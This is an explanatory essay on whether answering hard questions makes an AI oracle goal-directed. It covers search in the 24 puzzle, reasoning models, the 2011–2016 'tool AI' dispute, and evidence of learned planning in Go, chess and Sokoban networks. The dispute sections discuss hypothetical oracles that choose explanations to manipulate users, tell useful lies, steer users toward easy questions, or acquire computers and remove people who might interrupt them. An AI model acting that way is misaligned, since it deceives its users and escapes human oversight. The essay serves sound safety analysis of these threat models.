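# Planning inside a single answer: whether answering hard questions makes a system goal-directed

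## What it means for a question-answering system to plan

A question-answering system is a computer system whose only intended output is an answer to a question. Writers on AI safety also call it an oracle. A person reads the answer and decides what to do about it, so the system itself doesn't move money or control machinery. For that reason, some researchers have proposed oracles as a safer kind of advanced AI. Others replied, in a dispute over "tool AI" that ran from 2011 to 2016, that a system cannot answer very hard questions well without planning, and that planning brings back the dangers of a system with goals. The strength of that reply depends on what "planning" means. The word can mean trying out a few options before settling on an answer, or working for years towards a private goal, and an argument can easily shift from the first meaning to the second.

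### How a language model arrives at an answer

Most question-answering systems today are built on a language model, a neural network (layers of simple connected units) that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token, the network runs its layers once, from first to last, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer turns the data into a somewhat more abstract form than the last, and the pass ends in a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred forward passes. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single forward pass does about as much computation for a question about the capital of France as for one about a proof in number theory.

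A chain of thought, which is text a model writes for itself before its final answer, is one way around that limit. Every token already written feeds into the later forward passes, so the model can use the text as scratch paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A model with one first went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that being up high or drowning has little to do with pencils and candles, and settled on the coffee bean. This single example, adapted from real responses, shows what the technique looks like but is little evidence of how often it helps.

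Developers can also train a model to do this well. Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones, and a reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes one recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question the model produces 16 outputs. Simple rules then score each output on two things only: whether the final answer is correct and whether the reasoning and the answer stand in the required format. What counts is how an output did against the other 15, which the company computes as

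A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the reward of the output in question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25. Each right output then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes outputs like the former more likely and outputs like the latter less so.

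This scheme does not grade the reasoning itself. Even so, during training, the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model the company trained this way, grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at alternative methods. These habits presumably drew on the many examples of human working-out in the model's earlier training data. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems. The gain required more test-time compute, the computation a trained system uses while answering a question.

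### Making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8

An old card puzzle is enough to define the remaining terms. The player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each number exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. One of the hardest sets is 3, 3, 8 and 8.

Someone who has seen the puzzle before can write down 8/(3 − 8/3) from memory, without comparing any options. A language model whose training text included the puzzle may do the same, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

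Without the memory, most people use a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a problem straight to a judgement without trying alternatives. "Look for 3 times 8" is a good one. The Math Doctors' *The 24 Game and Kin*, from a site where mathematicians answer readers' questions, applies it to 3, 8, 2 and 1: the product of 3 and 8 is 24, the leftover 2 and 1 make 2 − 1 = 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves 24 unchanged. The rule gives an equally promising start on 3, 3, 8 and 8, but it fails. The leftovers are another 3 and 8, and one operation turns those into 11, 5, −5, 24, 3/8 or 8/3, never into a 0 or a 1 that would leave the first 24 unchanged. Using them one at a time also fails.

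That leaves search, which means generating several candidates, evaluating them and keeping the best when the question comes in. *PEA* (2025) states the puzzle in this form, as a test (does the expression equal 24?), an enumeration of all valid expressions, and a verdict on whether any of them passes. Four numbers can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders, and the three gaps between them can be filled with four operators in 4³ = 64 ways. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) multiplies these to get 1,536 but leaves out the brackets. Four numbers can be bracketed in five ways, and 1,536 × 5 = 7,680, the figure a programmer gave in Rosetta Code's *Talk:24 game/Solve* (2009), remarking that a computer gets through them in almost no time. For 3, 3, 8 and 8, swapping identical numbers changes nothing, so there are only 6 distinct orders and 1,920 expressions.

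Planning is search over sequences of steps, where each step is judged by what it leads to. One of the Math Doctors does this on paper to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a puzzle with 1,920 possible expressions, which hardly anyone would check by hand. He first combines two of the numbers, which leaves a smaller puzzle with three. There are 14 of these, including 6, 8, 8 (from 3 + 3) and 8/3, 3, 8 (from 8 ÷ 3). He then lists every pair that could be combined next, works out what each pair can make, and checks whether any result can be combined with the remaining number to make 24. The first eight rows of his table fail, but in the ninth, 3 − 8/3 is 1/3, and dividing the remaining 8 by 1/3 gives 24.

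*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) sets up the same procedure with a language model. The model proposes possible next steps, rates each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" for reaching 24, and continues the search from the better ones. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) likewise has the model estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct final answer. These ratings are quick judgements, so the search itself still relies on heuristics and can go wrong in the same way they do. The Math Doctors call 8/(3 − 8/3) the last thing you would try, since people avoid fractions as intermediate values. A model whose ratings had the same bias would discard 8/3 at the first step and miss the solution.

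This puzzle is a useful example because making the 1/3 is an instrumental step, one taken only because it helps to reach something else. 1/3 is no closer to 24 than the numbers on the cards were, and the player needs it only because 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24. Working backward makes this easier to see. If the last operation is 8 divided by something, that something has to be 1/3, so the player now has to make 1/3 from 3, 3 and 8, a subgoal that was not in the question. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reasons both forward from the four numbers and backward from the target, and attributes a higher success rate on this game to the added backward reasoning.

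Solving an arithmetic puzzle can involve subgoals, but how goal-directed the solver is depends on how far its behaviour is explained by a tendency to bring about a certain outcome across changing obstacles. If the puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, replacing the 8s with 7s makes a memorised expression useless, while a search still reaches 24 with 7 × (3 + 3/7). By that measure, the solver that searches is more goal-directed than the one that remembers. But the outcome it keeps reaching is a correct line of arithmetic, and it would take a further argument to show that the system pursues any other goal.

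### Three claims

The worry about question-answering systems that plan combines three claims that people often make together: hard questions require search, the search happens inside the answering system, and the search serves a goal beyond answering the question. Each claim can be true while the next is false.

Suppose someone tries to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 by typing one expression after another into a pocket calculator. Unless they remember the solution, they have to search for it. The person does all the searching, while the calculator answers every query correctly just by running a fixed procedure for each operation.

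The boundary is harder to draw with language models. In *Tree of Thoughts*, the researchers' own program keeps track of the partial solutions and prompts the model again at each one, while the model only proposes and rates. Whether the search is "inside the system" then depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model together with the program around it. *PEA* offers a sharper contrast. When program code did the enumerating, every model in the comparison solved all of the 100 hardest puzzles in a standard collection, while OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 60 of them with a chain of thought. The o1 result dates from early 2025 and doesn't indicate how well current models would do. The perfect scores show that a system can give answers that depend on exhaustive search without the language model itself having searched. If a model does search unaided, it may do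 so visibly in its chain of thought or hidden within its forward passes, and the two possibilities require quite different evidence.

A route planner asked for the fastest way between two towns compares many sequences of roads. The route it returns may begin by heading away from the destination to reach a motorway. That is an instrumental step, and it comes from a search inside the answering system. But nothing in the software favours the driver actually getting there, and the route is just as good if the driver looks at it and decides to stay at home.

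A human consultant asked how to cut a company's costs weighs the options in her head, as the route planner does in its memory. Unlike the planner, she may also want the company to take her advice, think well of her and hire her again. Suppose two plans would serve the client equally well and one of them calls for a follow-up contract. If she recommends that one because she wants the contract, her search has served an aim beyond the question. A more scrupulous colleague might choose the same plan by tossing a coin, and the client could not tell from a single report which consultant had chosen it for the contract.

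### Aims at answers and aims at outcomes

The consultant and the route planner differ in the kind of aim their search serves. An aim confined to the answer is satisfied once the answer has the right content, whatever happens afterwards, while satisfying an aim at world outcomes depends on what happens in the world, including the effects of giving the answer.

The 24 puzzle is the clear case of an aim confined to the answer. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024) gives the main test: simplify the proposed expression and check whether it equals 24, a job that the paper leaves to a standard software library for algebra. The rules of the puzzle add a second test, that the expression uses each of the four given numbers exactly once. Nothing beyond the expression and those four numbers enters into either. The verdict is the same if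 the reader wins a card game with the answer, loses it, or never reads it. (Which kind of aim a model ends up with after training on tests like this is a separate question, which researchers took up from 2019.)

The same puzzle can also serve the other kind of aim. A parent once asked the Math Doctors how to make 24 from 9, 2, 8 and 7, and a tutor hinted that she should make 32 − 8. As an answer, this breaks the puzzle's rules, since 32 is not one of the given numbers and the 9, the 2 and the 7 go unused. The tutor chose it to help her find (7 + 9) × 2 − 8 herself, which she did. He was aiming for an effect in the world, that somebody would learn something, and the aim was benign.

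Questions about the world make the distinction harder to apply. A system that answers "Which of these policies would lower unemployment most?" has to model the effects of each policy, and a good answer may trace long chains of consequences. The system can still aim only to predict correctly. It aims at outcomes in the world once it chooses its answer partly for the effects the answer will have. For example, it might word a forecast so that readers will act on it, or pick from several true replies the one that will lead the government to adopt a particular policy.

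## 2011 to 2016: the dispute over tool AI and oracles

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, was looking into the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to make sure that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual work that people can, would be friendly to humans. Karnofsky asked one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, why a computer that can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action shouldn't be built to report the results instead of acting on them. They argued about this by email for six weeks and then published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

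Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The user names a destination, the software compares routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He sketched the AGI version as a short program, which amounts to finding

a* = the action a in A with the highest U(f(a, D)).

Here A is the set of possible actions, D is a fixed set of data, f predicts the outcome of each action, and U scores how well that outcome matches what the user asked for. The program then reports a*, with predictions that the user can explore. Karnofsky thought that only f had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

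A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, named the two alternatives "tool" and "agent". Both start by calculating which action would do best. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well. IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, for example, spoke its answers on television, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky argued that programmers can have a system summarise its calculation instead of acting on it wherever they can separate the calculation from what comes after it.

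Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle as the term was then used. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine various methods of controlling an oracle. Karnofsky complained that they assumed the oracle was an agent shut in a box, with a drive of its own. He thought his tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but would have no reason to deceive anyone. He accepted that a tool searches internally, but denied that the search serves any aim of the tool's own.

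### Too many plans to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered for it. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed the proposal a "planning oracle" and began with the part of Karnofsky's program that runs through all possible actions. Even Google Maps can't do that. Yudkowsky said he would start designing it with A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

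f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. (This f is a different quantity from Karnofsky's prediction function.) A partial route that has taken 40 minutes, with an estimated 30 to go, scores 70. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route to reach the top of the list is the best one. A faster variant, weighted A*, multiplies h by a number w greater than 1 and guarantees only that the route costs no more than w times the minimum. With w = 1.5, a driver could get a 90-minute route when a 60-minute one exists. Which acceptable route comes out depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on what the driver wanted.

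Harder problems don't even have a good h, the estimate of how far a position is from the solution. A computer can work out exactly what any turn of a Rubik's Cube does, but no perfect measure of that distance exists. By Yudkowsky's count, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software. To beat them at such problems, an oracle would also have to do original computer science, so doing everyday human planning faster would not be enough.

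Because the oracle can't try every plan, it needs a way to generate promising ones. It then has to predict what each would cause, which takes a model of the world that includes people, and rank the results by a formal statement of what the user wants. An agent needs the same machinery, and Yudkowsky expected the two kinds of system to be much more alike internally than they appear from the outside. By the time the oracle displays a plan, it has already found a way to change the world and predicted that it will work, though someone still has to carry it out.

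That is a good argument that a tool's answers could be dangerous. Karnofsky had already told Tallinn that such a system would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the software itself. But the argument doesn't show that the search has an aim of its own. To argue that it does, Yudkowsky turned to what happens between the search and the person.

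### Explaining the plan

Karnofsky relied on the user to look at the options and reject bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that reporting a plan is itself a hard problem. If someone asked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn had to move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences, ending in positions scored by heuristic. An oracle might also recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted.

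If the system is required to produce plans that people can understand, it has to predict what its user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and choose among explanations on that basis. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system accurately reports that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. Rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs would let the system tell useful lies, and rewarding the user's happiness would favour talking the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

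All of them depend on the system choosing its words for their effect on the reader, which means it already aims at outcomes in the world. Karnofsky's design avoids this, at least in theory. It scores each plan by its predicted consequences, and a fixed interface then breaks the highest-scoring plan into steps and displays the predictions. The search is transparent in the sense that anyone can look up the options and their scores, even if nobody could read them all. The interface needs no model of the user, just as Google Maps needs none to draw a route.

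Tallinn doubted that this could last as the tool became more capable. He argued that a system that couldn't predict individual people would be a narrow AI that was safe only because it was weak. Karnofsky answered that it might be impossible to predict people precisely at any level of intelligence, since humans can't predict what a given insect will do next despite being much smarter. He may be right, but a system can learn which explanations people tend to accept without precisely predicting what each person will do. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for answers that nobody can check, where designers have the most reason to train a system to give explanations that satisfy the reader.

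### When the best plan uses the planner

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in a short post, *Tools want to become agents*, that even a tool that worked perfectly could cause trouble if people took its advice. He imagined a tool that has to find the best plan for reaching some goal with its user's money, energy and influence. The best plans use those resources most effectively, but the tool is itself one of the resources, and possibly the cleverest. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

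Suppose a delivery firm asks a tool AI for the cheapest way to run its vans. The tool could print a schedule every morning for a dispatcher to follow. But the firm would save more fuel if the software sent instructions straight to the drivers all day and reacted to every traffic jam, so an accurate ranking would put direct control first. Advice to give the software control might not be this easy to recognise. Armstrong pointed out that a complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool so often and follow its advice so reliably that it in effect acts through them.

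In the comments, one reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create agents to continue the work, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. The reader answered that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Someone defending the post conceded that it is easy to construct a toy case where the argument works, and that the real question was how far the toy case generalises.

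Armstrong also wrote that the tool would be "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, but his argument does not support that claim. The delivery firm's tool ranks direct control first because that would save the most fuel. Nothing in the example makes the tool prefer that the firm take its advice, so its aim is still limited to the answer.

The danger here is that people will do what a correct answer recommends, and Tallinn had pointed out in 2011 that this might take little work. A trivial "master" program could repeatedly question the oracle and carry out each reply. In his example, the program keeps asking which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought that connecting Google Maps to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But Yudkowsky thought the temptation was normal, since AI programmers were already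 more interested in self-driving cars than in maps.

### What an oracle might do to find an answer

A system could also do harm before it had answered anything. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) had observed that a person who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel any goal at work, though they had to be willing to answer, turn their head and look at a watch. He argued that an oracle likewise "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose a strategy for the problem and decide what information to acquire. He measured the strength of this process by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. But we can infer little about what a target is from how small it is. A program that finds a working expression among the 1,920 candidates for 3, 3, 8 and 8 also hits a small target, and it has no aim outside the puzzle. The stronger argument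 that competence at hard problems implies wanting something came later, from 2021.

Tallinn proposed a test for anyone who claimed to have a safe oracle design. They would imagine asking the oracle something extremely hard, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check). They would then explain what guarantees that the powerful parts of the system working towards an answer cause no harmful side effects. On the phone, Tallinn had given Karnofsky the extreme case of an oracle that converts the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer.

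Nick Bostrom described how this could come about in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the passages at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A programmer writes a formal test for success and leaves the software to find something that passes. If the space of possible solutions is huge, good software will also plan its own search, including which regions to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It will judge these plans by a measure such as the probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. A plan that begins by acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt would do well on that measure. Bostrom thought that software would find such plans only once it was capable enough. He suggested that it might then be better to build an agent on purpose, so that programmers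 could see more easily which criteria decide its output.

In this scenario, even a system that aims only to answer the question can cause damage through the instrumental steps it takes on the way. This can happen only if the software considers steps in the outside world when it plans its search and has some means of carrying them out. Karnofsky's design allows neither. The data are fixed, and a tool that would do better with more data can only recommend that people collect it. Tallinn objected that in a full AGI the prediction function was effectively "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that prediction is a formula applied to digital inputs, and that any system that compares several actions must be able to estimate their effects without performing them.

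Karnofsky is clearly right about a program like A*, which searches only over stretches of road. That reasoning doesn't extend to a system that writes and runs its own code while doing original computer science, because running code is already a way of acting.

Gwern also summarises two of Bostrom's worries about an oracle that answers many questions over time. The oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Either would require an aim that extends past the current question, because if only the present answer counts, the system gains nothing from making the next question easier.

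### Choosing what to compute next

Gwern argues in an essay that agents will be worth more money than tools and will also be better at answering questions. The second argument rests partly on what Gwern calls "actions internal to a computation", the choices a network makes while working out a single output.

One example is attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network concentrate on part of its input. The network computes a weight for each part, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average, so parts with weights near zero barely affect the result. A translation system with attention can focus on the words in the original sentence that matter for the next word it produces. Gwern credits the technique with many of the performance gains of the period.

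In adaptive computation, a network also determines after each round of processing whether to run another. Training has to penalise each round, since a network that only had to minimise its errors would spend as long as possible on every problem. If the penalty is 0.01 per round and another round would lower the expected error by 0.03, the network should run it. Once the expected gain drops to 0.005, the network should stop and answer. Computer scientists have a formal theory of such choices, which weighs the time and resources a computation takes against how much it improves the final decision. Other designs learn what to store in an external memory and when to look it up.

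The benefit of choosing is easiest to calculate when a system chooses its training data. Suppose a component works below some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees and fails above it. Finding the limit to within about one degree takes on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures. Always testing halfway between the highest known success and the lowest known failure takes about ten, because each test halves the remaining range. In the general form that Gwern cites, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

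Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents outperform pure tools. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it does exactly what a tool would do. It therefore does as well as the tool when acting doesn't help, and better when it does. The argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operate long enough to make up for what it loses while exploring. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

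The claim that internal choices improve answers was the best-supported claim in the dispute, because by 2016 researchers had built many systems that made such choices and had measured the gains. But it used "action" so broadly that computing an attention weight counted as one. An attention weight is a number in a formula, and a network can compute it without representing anything about its answer's effects on the world. Nearly all current language models rely on attention, so by this standard they act every time they produce a token, even for trivial tasks.

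Gwern would reject the distinction between these choices and ordinary actions. He sees only layers between an algorithm's core and the outside world, and the more of those layers a system can model and control, the more it can do. He even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Drivers follow its routes, the traffic changes, and their phones send back new data, while Google presumably tests variations on its users to increase usage. Seen that way, the service as a whole pursues an outcome. This doesn't refute Karnofsky's point about the software that compares routes, which gets no reward when a driver follows one. But a search that doesn't pursue an outcome can become part of a system that does when a business uses it for its own aims.

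### Guesses about systems nobody had built

Much of the disagreement could not be settled in 2012, because there was no system that could take an arbitrary hard question and plan its way to an answer, and so none to inspect for whether it modelled its users or considered acquiring more hardware. Tallinn put the chance at under 10% that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help to create a different kind of AGI. He based that figure on how many things had to be true at once, and thought the chance was probably under 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky replied that one can rephrase any prediction as a long list of conditions. He thought he and Tallinn differed mainly in their intuitions about how people would use such systems and in how they dealt with uncertainty.

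The tool proposal assumed that calculating and acting would be separate steps in the code, so programmers could leave out the second. Karnofsky said he was "not highly confident" that intelligence inherently works this way. The proposal also assumed that a system built only to make predictions would not behave like an agent. In a later addition to his essay, Gwern writes that the danger of planning processes inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, yet it could imitate agents well. Imitating an agent on request falls short of having an agent's aims, but it shows that a system's answers can contain agent-like behaviour even when programmers leave out the instruction to act.

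Karnofsky also expected AGI to come from people working out how human prediction operates and then programming it into better hardware. He told Tallinn that learning by trial and error could in theory produce a superhuman chess player, but that producing general intelligence this way would seem to require a perfect simulation of the entire real world. Even in chess, as he understood the history, the winning programs had come from humans writing the right algorithm. That was a fair description in 2011, but within a few years, programs that had taught themselves by playing against their own copies were beating the ones people had written.

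## From 2017: learned judgement and runtime search in game-playing networks

One of those self-taught programs was AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program, but the network can also play alone. Comparing the two ways of playing shows how much of the skill depends on searching during the game.

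The network turns a board position s into two outputs,

(p, v) = f(s),

where p gives a probability for each legal move and v estimates who will win. Playing alone, the network simply makes the move with the highest p. The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. It follows a promising line of moves to a new position, runs the network there, and uses the resulting v to update its estimate of every move along the line. It tries moves with a high p first and returns most often to those that turn out well. After many such rounds it plays the move it has visited most.

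Go programs have Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. The complete program was rated 5185, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017), and its network without search was rated 3055. DeepMind's graph shows the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 3500, so the network alone was a strong player but weaker than that version. Adding search raised its rating by 2130 points.

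### Absorbing search during training

The network playing alone still benefited from search, because it had learned from the results of earlier searches. At each position in a training game, the program ran its tree search and recorded π, the share of visits that each move received. When the game ended, it also recorded the result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

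(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) The first term rewards predicting the winner, and the second pulls p towards the conclusions of the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training pushes the network's figure up towards 60%. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

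Researchers call this amortization. The developer runs the search once, during training, which spreads the computation over all the later positions where the network can reuse what it learned. A single forward pass can then give a judgement that used to take many rounds of search.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far this substitution can go. He used self-play to train about 200 networks at Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then had them play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute at the same playing strength. A network that needed a 450-node search could play as well with about 30 nodes after ten times as much training, and with 2 after a hundred times as much. The trade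 continued down to a single node, which means no search at all.

Jones had expected that the same improvement in play would take much less compute at test time than in training. His explanation for the result is that a search during play only has to solve the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. This also means that replacing search with more training is worthwhile only for a system that will face many similar problems.

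Jones's best networks played Hex perfectly on a 9×9 board, which is a small problem. The minimum compute for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that trend continued, ten more rows and columns would multiply the compute needed by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. Extra compute may also help less in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago grew much more slowly with training compute than in Jones's Hex data.

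### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test in chess, a game far too large for perfect play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Computing the resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate directly from the position and the move.

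To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is technically a small search, since the program compares candidate moves, but it isn't planning, because the program never examines the opponent's possible replies. Any look-ahead would have to happen inside the network.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. It could not have done this from memory, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

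Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among several programs, with 400 games for each pair. The ratings below come from that tournament and are not comparable with ratings from games against people.

| Program | Network alone | With search during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero) | 1777 or 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program of the same design) | 2292 or 2418 | 2858 |
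| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16 | none | 2711 or 2935 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the lower figure is for a network that outputs a move directly, and the higher figure is for a network that rates the position after each legal move. Stockfish scored 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, as it had when producing the training data, and 2935 when it could divide about the same total time freely. With search, AlphaZero and Leela each scored more than 400 points above their higher figure without it.

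The program also used Stockfish to choose among the transformer's top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, because the transformer sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game. Its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

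Networks without search have continued to improve. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network that used a single forward pass per move and won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100. But the strongest programs still search. On an April 2026 computer rating list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish is rated 3652 and Leela 3444, both with search.

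These results weaken the claim that a system must search to answer hard questions well. A network can play very good chess without a separate search program if it has learned from searches of enough similar positions. How much runtime search a system needs therefore depends on how closely new questions resemble the ones it learned from. But strong play doesn't show whether the network has replaced search with heuristics or has learned to do some searching within its own layers.

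Ruoss and colleagues found that a smaller version of their network solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers and 81.3% with 16, but did no better with 32. The improvement hints at step-by-step calculation, because more layers leave more room for it, but they also leave room for more elaborate heuristics. Researchers have to examine the network's internal calculations to tell these apart.

### Reading a network's activations

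The numbers that a network computes between its input and its output are its activations. In probing, researchers record them over many games together with some fact about each position, such as the direction in which a box will later leave a certain square. They then train a very simple classifier, the probe, to predict that fact from the activations. A linear probe has one list of weights w for each possible answer and computes

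score = w · g,

where g is the list of activations. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. A probe this simple can't do much planning of its own, so if it predicts moves that are still far off, the network has probably already worked them out. Researchers also train the same probe on the raw board, to check how much it can predict without the network's help.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so a successful probe doesn't show that the information affects the network's moves. Researchers test this by changing the activations and watching what the network does. If w is the list of weights for "left", adding w to the activations g raises the probe's score for "left", and a network that uses this information should then push the box left.

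Activation patching needs two nearly identical inputs, such as a chess position and a copy with one pawn moved. Researchers run the network on both, then run it on the original again while replacing one small group of activations with the corresponding values from the altered copy. If the network's choice of move changes sharply, those activations carried information that the choice depended on.

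### The Sokoban player

Much of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether a network could learn to plan without being designed to. They trained a network called DRC by reinforcement learning, with rewards but no simulator of the game and no search procedure. DRC runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations from one move to the next. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large network without this memory solved 96%, and three networks whose designs imitated planning methods solved between 56% and 84%.

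Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time. To test the effect of extra time, they forced DRC to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation but no new information. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network, which also had a memory but didn't arrange it like the board, gained nothing from waiting.

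Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network. A linear probe could predict from its activations which way each box would move, with over 90% accuracy as much as 50 steps ahead. When they changed the activations to send a box in a different direction, the network moved it that way in 49.3% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three other directions worked. Many of the failures were moves that would obviously have trapped the box.

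Six extra thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and the probe showed the plan growing longer and more accurate during those steps. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels. Waiting much longer didn't help, and performance fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

The network had also learned to give itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this gave the network time to improve its plan, since the plan changed faster during these loops than at other times. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with an equal number of idle steps, the network took the same route for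 at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. Walking in a circle is an instrumental step that nobody programmed, and its only use is to improve later moves.

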